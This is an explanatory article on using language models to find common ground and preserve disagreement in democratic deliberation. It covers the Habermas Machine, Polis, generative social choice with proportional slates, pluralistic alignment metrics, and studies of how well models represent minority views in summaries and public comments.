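Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that writes single statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The participants never talk to each other. The process has five steps:

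1. Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to get several winners, and the participants then rank those themselves.
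5. Each person writes a private critique of the top statement. The system uses the critiques to write new statements, the participants rank them, and they finally choose between the best original and the best revision.

The researchers trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. But because the model also receives each person's written opinion, it can give the same statement a high score for one person and a low score for another.

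The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the statement that beats every other one head-to-head, if one exists. Among the three designs for the square, it would pick A, which the Borda count passed over. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model may write the same thing in several ways. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this simulated election was the part of the system most responsible for statements that groups endorsed.

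The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who could earn a bonus for writing the group's favourite. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

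Participants also preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They ranked revisions based on their critiques above revisions that ignored them, so they weren't just rewarding their own extra effort.

### What happens to the minority?

To see whose views the group statements reflected, the researchers used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best explained the positions of the group statements. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques raised the minority's influence somewhat above its share of the group.

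This is a rough measure, because a text's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. Outside raters also saw no clear difference in how well the machine and the human mediators included the minority view.

The participants' own opinions, however, moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that ended up unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge, so the mediation seems to have changed people's minds. In a separate online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

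People may have changed their opinions for good reasons. But if a council ran this process and kept only the final opinions, it would have no record of how divided its residents were at the start. It should store the original opinions and the critiques along with the statement.

Like the comparisons behind a single reward score, the simulated election ignores how much is at stake for each person. If residents ranked statements as they rank the two street plans, full closure would win by 88 votes to 12. Spang and Coeckelbergh object to this in their response to the study, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. An earlier version of the system did use the strength of people's preferences, and one setting considered only the most dissatisfied participant. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* acknowledges that using preference strength brings back the problems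 of comparing utilities between people and of people exaggerating what they want.

### Agreement through vague wording

Everybody on the street could accept "Traffic should be managed fairly" because it doesn't rule out any plan. A system that looks for the most widely endorsed statement may therefore end up choosing one that is just as vague.

The machine's developers raise this worry themselves in a 2026 essay, warning that aiming for endorsement in large groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They say this didn't happen in the small groups they tested, and outside raters did find the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. They also point out that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse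 a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't agree with all of it.

This answers the objection only if the statement describes the disagreement, and an endorsement rating doesn't show whether it does. A clear, informative paragraph about everyone's wish for a safer street could still leave out exemptions. The council could check which of its plans the statement rules out. If it rules out none, residents may have agreed only on the wording.

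The essay accepts that the results may not carry over to larger groups. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if 12% of the residents depended on cars and were assigned to tables at random, about 28% of the tables would have none of them, and most of the others would have only one or two. If the table statements left out these residents' needs, the later rounds would have no record of them.

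Palomo Hernández (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, arguing that the design overstates how desirable agreement is and reduces people's part in deliberation to writing and rating opinions in private. The developers think people may be more honest in private, when nobody is judging them, but acknowledge that this may do less to build trust and empathy than meeting in person.

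### Voting on what other people wrote

Polis, an online platform that has informed national policy in Taiwan and Australia, keeps the participants' own words. People submit short statements and vote on each other's. Polis then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements the groups agree or disagree about. According to *Habermolt* (2026), the aim is to map the disagreement instead of producing a single consensus statement.

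Such a map also makes it possible to look for statements with support across opposed groups. One simple way to do this is to multiply the shares of each group that agree. Suppose the software has separated the 88 residents who prefer full closure from the 12 who need a car, and they vote on three statements:

| Statement | Agreement among the 88 | Agreement among the 12 | Agreement overall | Product |
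|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street completely | 95% | 0% | 84% | 0 |
| Close it, but exempt people who need a car | 75% | 100% | 78% | 0.75 |
| The council should listen to residents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Full closure has more support overall than closure with exemptions, but the product ranks exemptions well ahead because both groups support them. But it ranks the empty third statement first, so this method also rewards vague wording. It gives the group of 12 as much influence as the group of 88, so a small group can block a statement that nearly everyone else wants. The method also depends on the software finding the right groups. If the 12 residents were scattered among larger groups, their objection to full closure would hardly affect the product.

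Polis relies on real votes, so nobody has to trust a model's guess about what a resident would say. But people have to keep reading and voting, and *Habermolt* notes that human attention limits how much such systems can do. Polis also can't highlight a compromise that no participant has written.

### Building a slate in proportion

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, let a language model write new statements, but use them to build a slate that represents distinct views in proportion to their support. Their method relies on two kinds of request to the model, which they call queries:

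- A discriminative query predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement as an expression of their view.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement with the highest possible r-th highest rating in that group. If r is the size of the whole group, the query looks for a statement that even its least satisfied member rates as highly as possible. If r is 1, it only has to please one person.

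Suppose there are n people and the slate has room for k statements, so each statement should stand for n/k people. The process builds the slate greedily, which means that it takes the best available statement in each round and never goes back to change it:

1. Find the statement that some n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Assign it to the n/k people who are predicted to rate it highest, and set them aside.
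4. Repeat with everyone who is left until the slate has k statements.

If n/k isn't a whole number, the process rounds it up or down in each round.

The resulting slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Let u_i(α) be person i's rating of statement α, and let ω(i) be the statement on the slate assigned to that person. The condition requires an assignment that gives every statement n/k people, rounded up or down, and for which no group S, statement α and rating θ satisfy all three of these:

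- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every person i in S
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S

In words, if every member of a group large enough to deserve a statement has been assigned one they rate lower than θ, then there is no statement that all of them would rate at θ or higher.

To see why the greedy process guarantees this, we can take any group of at least n/k people who would all rate some statement at θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which the process sets aside a member of the group, all of them are still available, so the process could choose their statement. The statement it does choose must be at least as good by its own measure, so everyone it sets aside in that round rates the chosen statement at θ or higher. That includes the member of the group, so the group has no valid complaint.

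Balanced assignment keeps a slate from misleading readers about how common each view is. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one statement for each view represents everyone but makes the group look evenly split. Balanced assignment gives the nine people most of the statements instead.

The condition also discourages vague statements, because it depends on how well a single statement captures a person's whole view. Fish and colleagues give an example in which a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are two vaguer statements that both people rate 2. Some other standards of proportionality add up each person's ratings across the slate, so they favour the two vague statements, which give each person a total of 4 instead of 3. Balanced justified representation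 requires the two specific ones.

### How large must the slate be?

On the street, n is 100. With eight statements, a group needs at least 100/8 = 12.5 people to have a claim, so the 12 residents who depend on cars are too few. With nine statements, the threshold drops to 100/9 ≈ 11.1, so they qualify.

Suppose people rate statements supporting the two plans as they rated the plans themselves. The 88 rate full closure 6 and exemptions 5, while the 12 rate full closure 0 and exemptions 10. A slate of eight statements that all support full closure would satisfy the condition, even though the 12 rate every one of them 0. A slate of nine such statements would violate it, because all 12 would prefer the exemptions statement, which they rate 10.

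Even then, the guarantee only protects one member of the group. Suppose the nine-statement slate contains "Close the street except to carers" and eight statements for full closure. One of the 12 relies on a carer who drives, and she rates the carers statement 10. The other 11 drive themselves and rate it 0, while the 88 rate it 5, the same as the exemptions statement. If she is assigned the carers statement along with ten of the 88, the slate satisfies the condition. The other 11 are assigned statements for full closure, but they fall short of the 11.1 people needed to object.

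The greedy process would do better than this. With nine statements, it first looks for one that 12 people would rate as highly as possible. The 12th-highest rating is 10 for exemptions and 6 for full closure, so it would choose exemptions and assign that statement to all 12 residents. A group below the threshold may also get a statement, but is not guaranteed one.

A larger slate protects smaller groups, but it also gives the committee more to read. To guarantee a claim for a view that 1% of people hold, the slate would need 100 statements. The council should therefore tell the committee how small a group its slate could have missed.

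### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and past voting, to describe their views in their own words and rate five example statements. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, answered the queries but was poor at identifying people who might agree. The researchers therefore used clustering to find like-minded groups and had GPT-4o write a statement for each.

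The process produced five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights and one clearly opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

A fresh sample of 100 US residents then rated how well the statements captured their views, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" (54) or "excellently" (30). Only one gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

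The researchers assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings, which raises the score. The 84% measures how well five statements can cover a population when each person gets a suitable one, not how people would react to a statement chosen for them in advance. A simpler slate, which GPT-4o wrote after reading all 100 people's answers in a single prompt, reached 78% under the same procedure, so a capable language model accounts for much of the result and the greedy process adds a smaller improvement.

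The researchers also looked for groups that could object to one slate by pointing to a statement on the other. The largest such group had five people for the main slate and nine for the simpler one, both fewer than the 20 needed for a violation. The group of five gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases, which the main slate didn't include.

Thousands of opinions may not fit into one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if a generative query is limited to slightly fewer than n/k people, no process can guarantee balanced justified representation for every population. But their proof uses contrived populations in which almost any small set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions have more structure than that, random samples are very likely to be enough, and the required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. It grows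 roughly with the fourth power of k, the length of the slate, so doubling the length requires a sample about 16 times as large.

### A word budget instead of a fixed number

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Each group controls a share of the words in proportion to its size. With a budget of 200 words for the street's 100 residents, the 12 who depend on cars control 24 words, enough for the 21-word statement "Close the street to traffic, but let in anyone who depends on a car, and the people who care for them." A small group can thus get a short statement instead of missing the cut-off.

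Their system, PROSE, also works with ordinary texts instead of detailed surveys. The researchers tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a budget of 160 words, and on comments by 41 people in a Polis discussion about Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a budget of 164 words. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people were predicted to give their assigned statement. The percentages give the share of 100 test statements that revealed a violation of the proportionality condition, so lower is better.

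| Texts | PROSE | Five statements of any length | One prompt with all the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, ratings evenly spread | 3.42 (19%) | 3.05 (31%) | 2.76 (65%) |
| Birth control reviews, ratings mostly extreme | 3.87 (14%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.10 (36%) |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 (10%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.75 (39%) |
| Bowling Green comments | 3.54 (5%) | 2.76 (22%) | 3.06 (13%) |

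PROSE had the highest ratings on all four sets, although its lead over the five-statement version on the obesity reviews could be due to chance. The five-statement slates were two to three times as long, but they often gave a few people statements that fitted them badly.

GPT-4o predicted the ratings for these slates, and no reviewer or resident rated them. It used a different and more expensive method than the one PROSE used to build the slates. Boehmer and colleagues found a relatively low correlation between the two methods' predictions. This makes the test more independent, but it also means that the same model's predictions of what the same people would like were rather different depending on the method.

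### What if the model misjudges people?

The proof for the original process assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly. If the model instead read the 12 letters about car access as mild support for full closure, nothing would lead the process to write a statement about exemptions. It would assign the 12 to full closure, and by its own figures everybody would appear well represented.

In the abortion trial, the model's predictions of ratings it hadn't been given were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. But the participants had spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers, and the model also had each participant's ratings of four other statements. A council with one short letter per resident would have much less information about each person.

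Boehmer and colleagues worked out how much of the guarantee survives such errors. They assume that predicted ratings are never wrong by more than β points. The generative query can fall short in three ways: its statement may please people by up to δ points less than it should, attract only a fraction γ of the possible supporters, or be the best only among statements that use a fraction μ of the allowed length. The guarantee then weakens in two ways:

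- A group may need to be 1/(γμ) times as large before it has a claim.
- The statement assigned to its best-represented member may fall up to 2β + δ points below θ.

For example, if β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.75, a group would need 20 people to claim a statement that normally requires 12. The best-represented member's statement could also be three points worse than the group's shared level, which is the difference between "excellently" and "moderately" on the abortion trial's scale. The researchers prove that no process can guarantee a loss in ratings smaller than 2β + δ.

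β is also the largest error for any person and statement, not the average error. The average of 0.93 points in the trial therefore can't be used in the formula, and one badly misread resident could make β so large that the guarantee means little. Boehmer and colleagues' simulations with random errors gave much better results than this worst case. But real errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that language models may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write in standard English, and the same problem would affect the Habermas Machine's predicted rankings.

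Better language models should reduce these errors, but a council would still need to check the predictions with the people concerned. The 2026 essay suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions. Fish and colleagues propose having people vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate, and adopting the slate only if the votes reveal no violation. If one of the 12 residents had written "Close it, but exempt people who need a car", and a slate of nine had left the group out, the votes on that statement would reveal the violation. With a slate of eight, 12 votes wouldn't be enough to show one.

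## How can one tell whether disagreement has survived, and how do current models do?

By voting on a slate, residents can show the council that the slate leaves a group out. A model's summary or a chatbot's answer about the street usually isn't put to a vote, so the council needs another way to check whether it preserves the residents' disagreement. The right check depends on what the text is for. A committee briefing should include every serious position, while a forecast of a local referendum should get the percentages right. If one of the 12 residents who depend on cars asks for help with a speech, the speech should make her case.

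### Three targets and their tests

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate target for each of these purposes. Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

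To test for Overton pluralism, researchers compare the views in a response with the views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani split the comparison into two numbers:

- coverage = views found in both the response and the population / views found in the population
- validity = views found in both the response and the population / views found in the response

Suppose residents hold three views and a response lists four, two of which match theirs. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2. If only coverage were measured, a model could improve its score by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds.

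Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the members of a particular population would. One common test is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the model's percentages and the real ones and halves the result. This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. A small distance can still hide a missing view. If 88 of 100 residents want full closure and 12 don't, a model that predicts all 100 want it is only 0.12 away from the true split. A prediction of 76 to 24 is equally far off but keeps both views. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing views separately.

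Steerable pluralism means following a specified perspective faithfully, not just changing answers when someone names one. Among the street's 30 residents over 65, 73% prefer full closure and 27% need exemptions. Suppose a model normally gives 88% of its answers for full closure and 12% for exemptions, but gives 30% and 70% when told to answer as an older resident. The instruction moves its answers in the right direction but much too far, almost tripling their distance from the older residents' real views, from 0.15 to 0.43.

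A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Wu and Bodhwani use the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" and suppose that 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. Three imaginary models could respond as follows.

| How the model answers | Covers the range | Follows a stated view | Matches the shares |
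|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all three positions every time, even when the user asks for one | Yes | No | No |
| Argues for whichever position the user names, and otherwise for broad expansion | No | Yes | No |
| Gives one position per answer, in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, whatever the user asks for | No | No | Yes |

Real models show something like the difference between the top and bottom rows. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined the finding that models give less varied answers after alignment training, the stage that makes them helpful and polite. Much of the apparent loss occurred because the trained models left out irrelevant answers and gave longer responses that each combined several of the original model's answers. This change would lower a model's score on a test of shares but might raise it on a test of coverage.

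### Whose disagreement?

A percentage can be right or wrong only about a particular group of people. "What the street wants" could refer to the people who live there, everyone who drives through, or the carers who visit. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is even less clear who the reference population should be for a general chatbot.

Naming a large population may not be enough either. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do, but the model reverses these figures.

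| | Group 1 choosing A | Group 2 choosing A | Everyone choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With only two options, the distance is the difference in the share choosing A. The model underestimates support by 60 points in one group and overestimates it by 60 points in the other, so the errors cancel overall. The model would work well for a council that only wanted to forecast a referendum, but a council that used it to decide which group to compensate would pay the wrong people.

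Small subgroups are harder to check, though. If a city surveyed 30 older people and 27% of them needed exemptions, the true figure could easily be 16 points higher or lower. A ten-point gap between the model's prediction and the survey result would therefore be little evidence that the model was wrong. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report each group's size and the uncertainty along with the result.

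Of the 70 works in their review, only 29 both pursued one of the three targets and compared the model with data from a defined group of people. If each paper is counted once for every combination of target and type of population, 18 entries concern matching shares, 16 following a perspective, and only four covering the range of views. All four used a whole population and none checked coverage within a country or subgroup, so they can't show which views people share across groups and which belong mainly to one. These counts depend on the search and the strict criteria, and the other 41 works include useful research on personas and inferred values. But a developer who says that a chatbot covers the views of older people, for example, would find little in this literature to support that claim.

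### Do chatbots cover the range of views?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the four studies of coverage. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight chatbots' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions, much as Polis does. They counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group rated it at least 4 on average.

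This method lets the people who hold a view decide whether an answer includes it. Suppose the 88 residents who prefer full closure rate an answer 5 and the 12 who need exemptions rate it 1. The average rating is high, at 4.52, but the answer scores 0.5 because it covers only one of the two views. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it, which would give 0.88.

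The eight models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemma 3-27B, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3-70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Choosing the best of the eight answers for each view would raise the score to only 0.69, so nearly a third of the views had no answer that represented them adequately.

The models often failed to satisfy even the largest group, so neglect of minority views doesn't fully explain their low scores. A hypothetical model that covered only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 did worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who hold the same view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes an average of 4 hard to reach. The scores are therefore a better guide to how the models compare than to how much disagreement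 they erase. All eight models are more than a year old.

An answer can be neutral without representing anyone's view, as when a chatbot says "traffic policy involves difficult trade-offs." When the researchers compared coverage with separate ratings of political slant, the models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to use neutrality as a substitute for coverage.

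Coverage also depends on how the user asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real online discussions into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answer includes. Coverage fell when users revealed their own beliefs. A resident who says she supports closure may therefore hear fewer arguments against it than a neighbour who asks without giving an opinion.

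Whether disagreement seems to have survived also depends on what counts as a view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by people and by language models on the topics they discuss and the broader perspectives that combine those topics. All the models covered perspectives considerably less well than topics. A summary of the street's letters could likewise mention "disabled access" but leave out the position that closure is acceptable only with exemptions.

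### Do summaries represent minority opinions?

A summariser has an easier task in one respect, since it is given the opinions and only has to condense them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models do this on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five models wrote 750 summaries, each of a sample of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary for how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it seemed suitable for policymakers.

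The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with real ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models: GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-4o-Mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-4, two DeepSeek models and eight sizes of Qwen3. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini.

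These scores are better than they look, because the judge's scale from 0 to 1 puts a human rating of 1 at 0.25 and a rating of 5 at 0.75. GPT-5-Mini's 0.62 is equivalent to about 4 out of 5, and the lowest score to about 3.4. The models improved as they received more opinions, but only up to about 100, so a council with a thousand letters can't assume that a summary of all of them will be better than a summary of a good sample.

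To test how well summaries represent minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They counted participants as a minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented these people less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, about 0.6 of a point on the five-point rating scale, and was about 0.02 on AI.

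People can be wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions that differed in meaning from others on the same side or topic. One participant, for example, used AI to help ferment kombucha. Most of the models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the larger gaps.

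Fewer than 10% of the people picked out by the two methods were the same. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something fairly common but uncertain, such as that more data was needed. A summary may represent such a person badly because they wrote little that it could include. This differs from leaving out a clear but rare argument, and the council would need to ask a follow-up question to fix it.

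The size of the gap is uncertain because DeliberationJudge rated the summaries on behalf of the people in these minorities, and it may be less accurate for unusual opinions because its training data included fewer of them. Some gap is also expected if a short summary is meant to give each view space in proportion to its support, though it is a fault if the summary is meant to cover the range of views. A slate deals with this by reserving room for any group above a stated size.

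### Sorting comments with newer models

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse public comments, and the choice of model can change what officials see. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about what shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. The models were Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral Medium, and the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model recorded whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and named the comment's main argument in a word or two.

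All four models were good at telling support from opposition, agreeing with human labels on 93% to 96% of a sample of 150 comments, but they organised the arguments very differently. GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced averages of 237 and 232 themes, while Llama produced 162 and Mistral 137. When the researchers reworded the instructions to one model, its lists of themes had an average overlap of 0.13, where 1 would mean identical lists. The overlap between different models was only 0.03. Some of the low overlap comes from word choice, because the measure treats "cost" and "expense" as unrelated, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. Still, an agency that checked only support and opposition would miss the differences in how the models organised the arguments.

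The researchers also gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories that human experts had drawn up. This suppressed the deepest disagreements between the models, although a comment that every model files under the same heading may still make three different arguments. In the street example, a fixed list without "exemptions" would produce perfect agreement in the same way. Najera and colleagues suggest keeping each model's label and sending the comments on which models differ to a human reader. In a trial with 40 comments, their human annotator often changed a label to a reading that none of the four models had offered. Comparing several models therefore helps to find difficult comments, but all the models may miss the same reading.

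### What models say when asked to comment

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can anticipate what the public would say. Before a US agency adopts a rule, it normally publishes a proposal and invites comments. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. These comments influence the rules. When agencies changed an existing provision, they took wording directly from 11% of the comments linked to it. For provisions they added, the figure was 26%.

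For 558 proposals, the researchers asked models how the rule should change and compared the models' suggestions with the claims in real comments. The models saw only the proposals, not the comments, so a poor score doesn't show that a model would misrepresent comments it has read. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-8B.

Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a commenter's claim. GPT-5 had the lowest share and Llama 3.3-70B the highest, so the stronger model was not better on this measure. GPT-4o-mini did the matching, and its results agreed with a human check on 87% of 52 pairs. An unmatched claim may still be a good one, and a real commenter can also raise a point that no one else does.

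The kinds of argument are more revealing than the match rate.

| Share of claims that | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from what is right or fair | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draw on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |

About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims. The models' comments also covered 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, while people's comments covered 46%. A model commenting on the street closure this way would suggest improvements to most paragraphs of the order, including the consultation timetable, but would probably not write that the plan leaves someone's mother without a carer.

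Spangher and colleagues then counted how often a model and a real commenter took the same side when both had addressed the same point.

| Model | Group it agreed with most | Group it agreed with least |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Government, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | Government, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Government, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
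| Llama 3.1-8B | Government, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions, partly because unions write mostly about safety, which accounts for three quarters of their claims but only 6% of the models'. Other human commenters also agreed least with unions, apparently based on fewer than ten comparisons, but Spangher and colleagues report that the models agreed with unions even less. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o-mini, so later models may not share it to the same degree.

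Giving a model a persona, such as a labour union, did little to help, so this is also a failure of steerable pluralism. Across seven personas, the share of matching claims rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. The personas changed the side a model took more than the arguments it used. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other rules raised its share of matching claims from 18.1% to 24.7%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information about what each group cares about, and that telling them to speak for the group can't supply it. They also suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule leads models to write like lawyers and officials, though they didn't test this.

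### Can training teach a model the right shares?

If instructions don't work, one could train a model on survey results. Researchers first have to decide how to measure the model's opinion. They can look at the probabilities it gives to each answer, or ask it to state what percentage of people would choose each one. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes these as the model's behaviour and its knowledge. The stated percentages usually resemble human opinion more closely, while the probabilities concentrate on one or two options. A model may correctly state that 12% of the street needs exemptions and still recommend full closure every time someone asks. Testing its stated percentages would then reveal little about the advice residents get.

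In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) directly trained the answer probabilities of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, using 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. On one question about education spending, 53.8% of people called it a top priority, 34.0% important, 8.2% a lower priority and 3.9% something that should not be done. Training rewarded the model for giving each answer a probability that matched the share of people who chose it.

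Jo measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are. Confusing "top priority" with "important" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "should not be done". The average error was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model hadn't seen. On the training questions it was 0.12, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

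Much of what the trained model learned may have been to be less certain. Flattening the original model's probabilities by the same amount on every question, without any training, reduced the error to 0.17. That is about half of the improvement, and it requires no knowledge of people's opinions.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others. The match improved in all but one combination. The largest gains came between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions. This is encouraging for a council that wants to predict opinions about traffic from survey data on parking, but a national survey may not cover any topic closely related to a local dispute.

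Open-ended answers were harder. Jo trained the same model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer in their own words. On new questions, the total variation distance fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and on 20% of them none of the model's answers matched one a person had given. Letters are more like these answers than like a multiple-choice survey. Training on the survey shares also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, and after the *Family Feud* training it often told jokes without the punchline.

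The survey experiment measured how closely responses matched those of Americans as a whole, so an improvement could hide the kind of reversal in Wu and Bodhwani's example. Other work gives reason to check for this. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, trained models on small pilot samples from a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. This balanced matching overall percentages, individual answers and the relationships between answers well, but its success varied across subsamples. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that models represent minority groups less accurately and tend by default towards the views of people with more education and higher status.

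### Who is missing from the texts?

A model can match its data perfectly and still misrepresent the public, because some people never wrote anything. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) compares the main sources of public feedback on AI. Records of chatbot use show what people do in ordinary life, but they leave out people who don't use chatbots and seldom show why someone asked or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask paid participants for these details, but the setting is less natural. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and Dai and others at a workshop she ran were unsure how this affects who takes part. The tests of coverage and summaries described above both used participants from Prolific, the standard platform for such studies, so the same doubt applies to their results.

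A council's letters have a different gap, because they come only from people who chose to write. Weighting can correct part of this. If 30% of residents are over 65 but they wrote only 10% of the letters, the council can raise their share to 30% by giving each of their letters about 3.9 times the weight of anyone else's. This works if the older people who wrote hold similar views to those who didn't. It fails if the missing residents were too ill to write, since they may well be the ones who depend on carers. Weighting also can't represent a group that sent no letters.

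Anthropic (2026) shows how much the choice of population can matter. Its first Anthropic Public Record surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. The company's 81,000 interviews reached only Claude users, so they could not have captured the second group's views. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the figures don't show that using AI makes people less worried.

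The survey also has gaps, because it drew on an online panel run by the polling company YouGov and covered only internet users aged 16 and over. Anthropic weighted the answers by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity, and gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. That margin accounts only for random sampling error, so it would be just as small if people who avoid online surveys held entirely different views.

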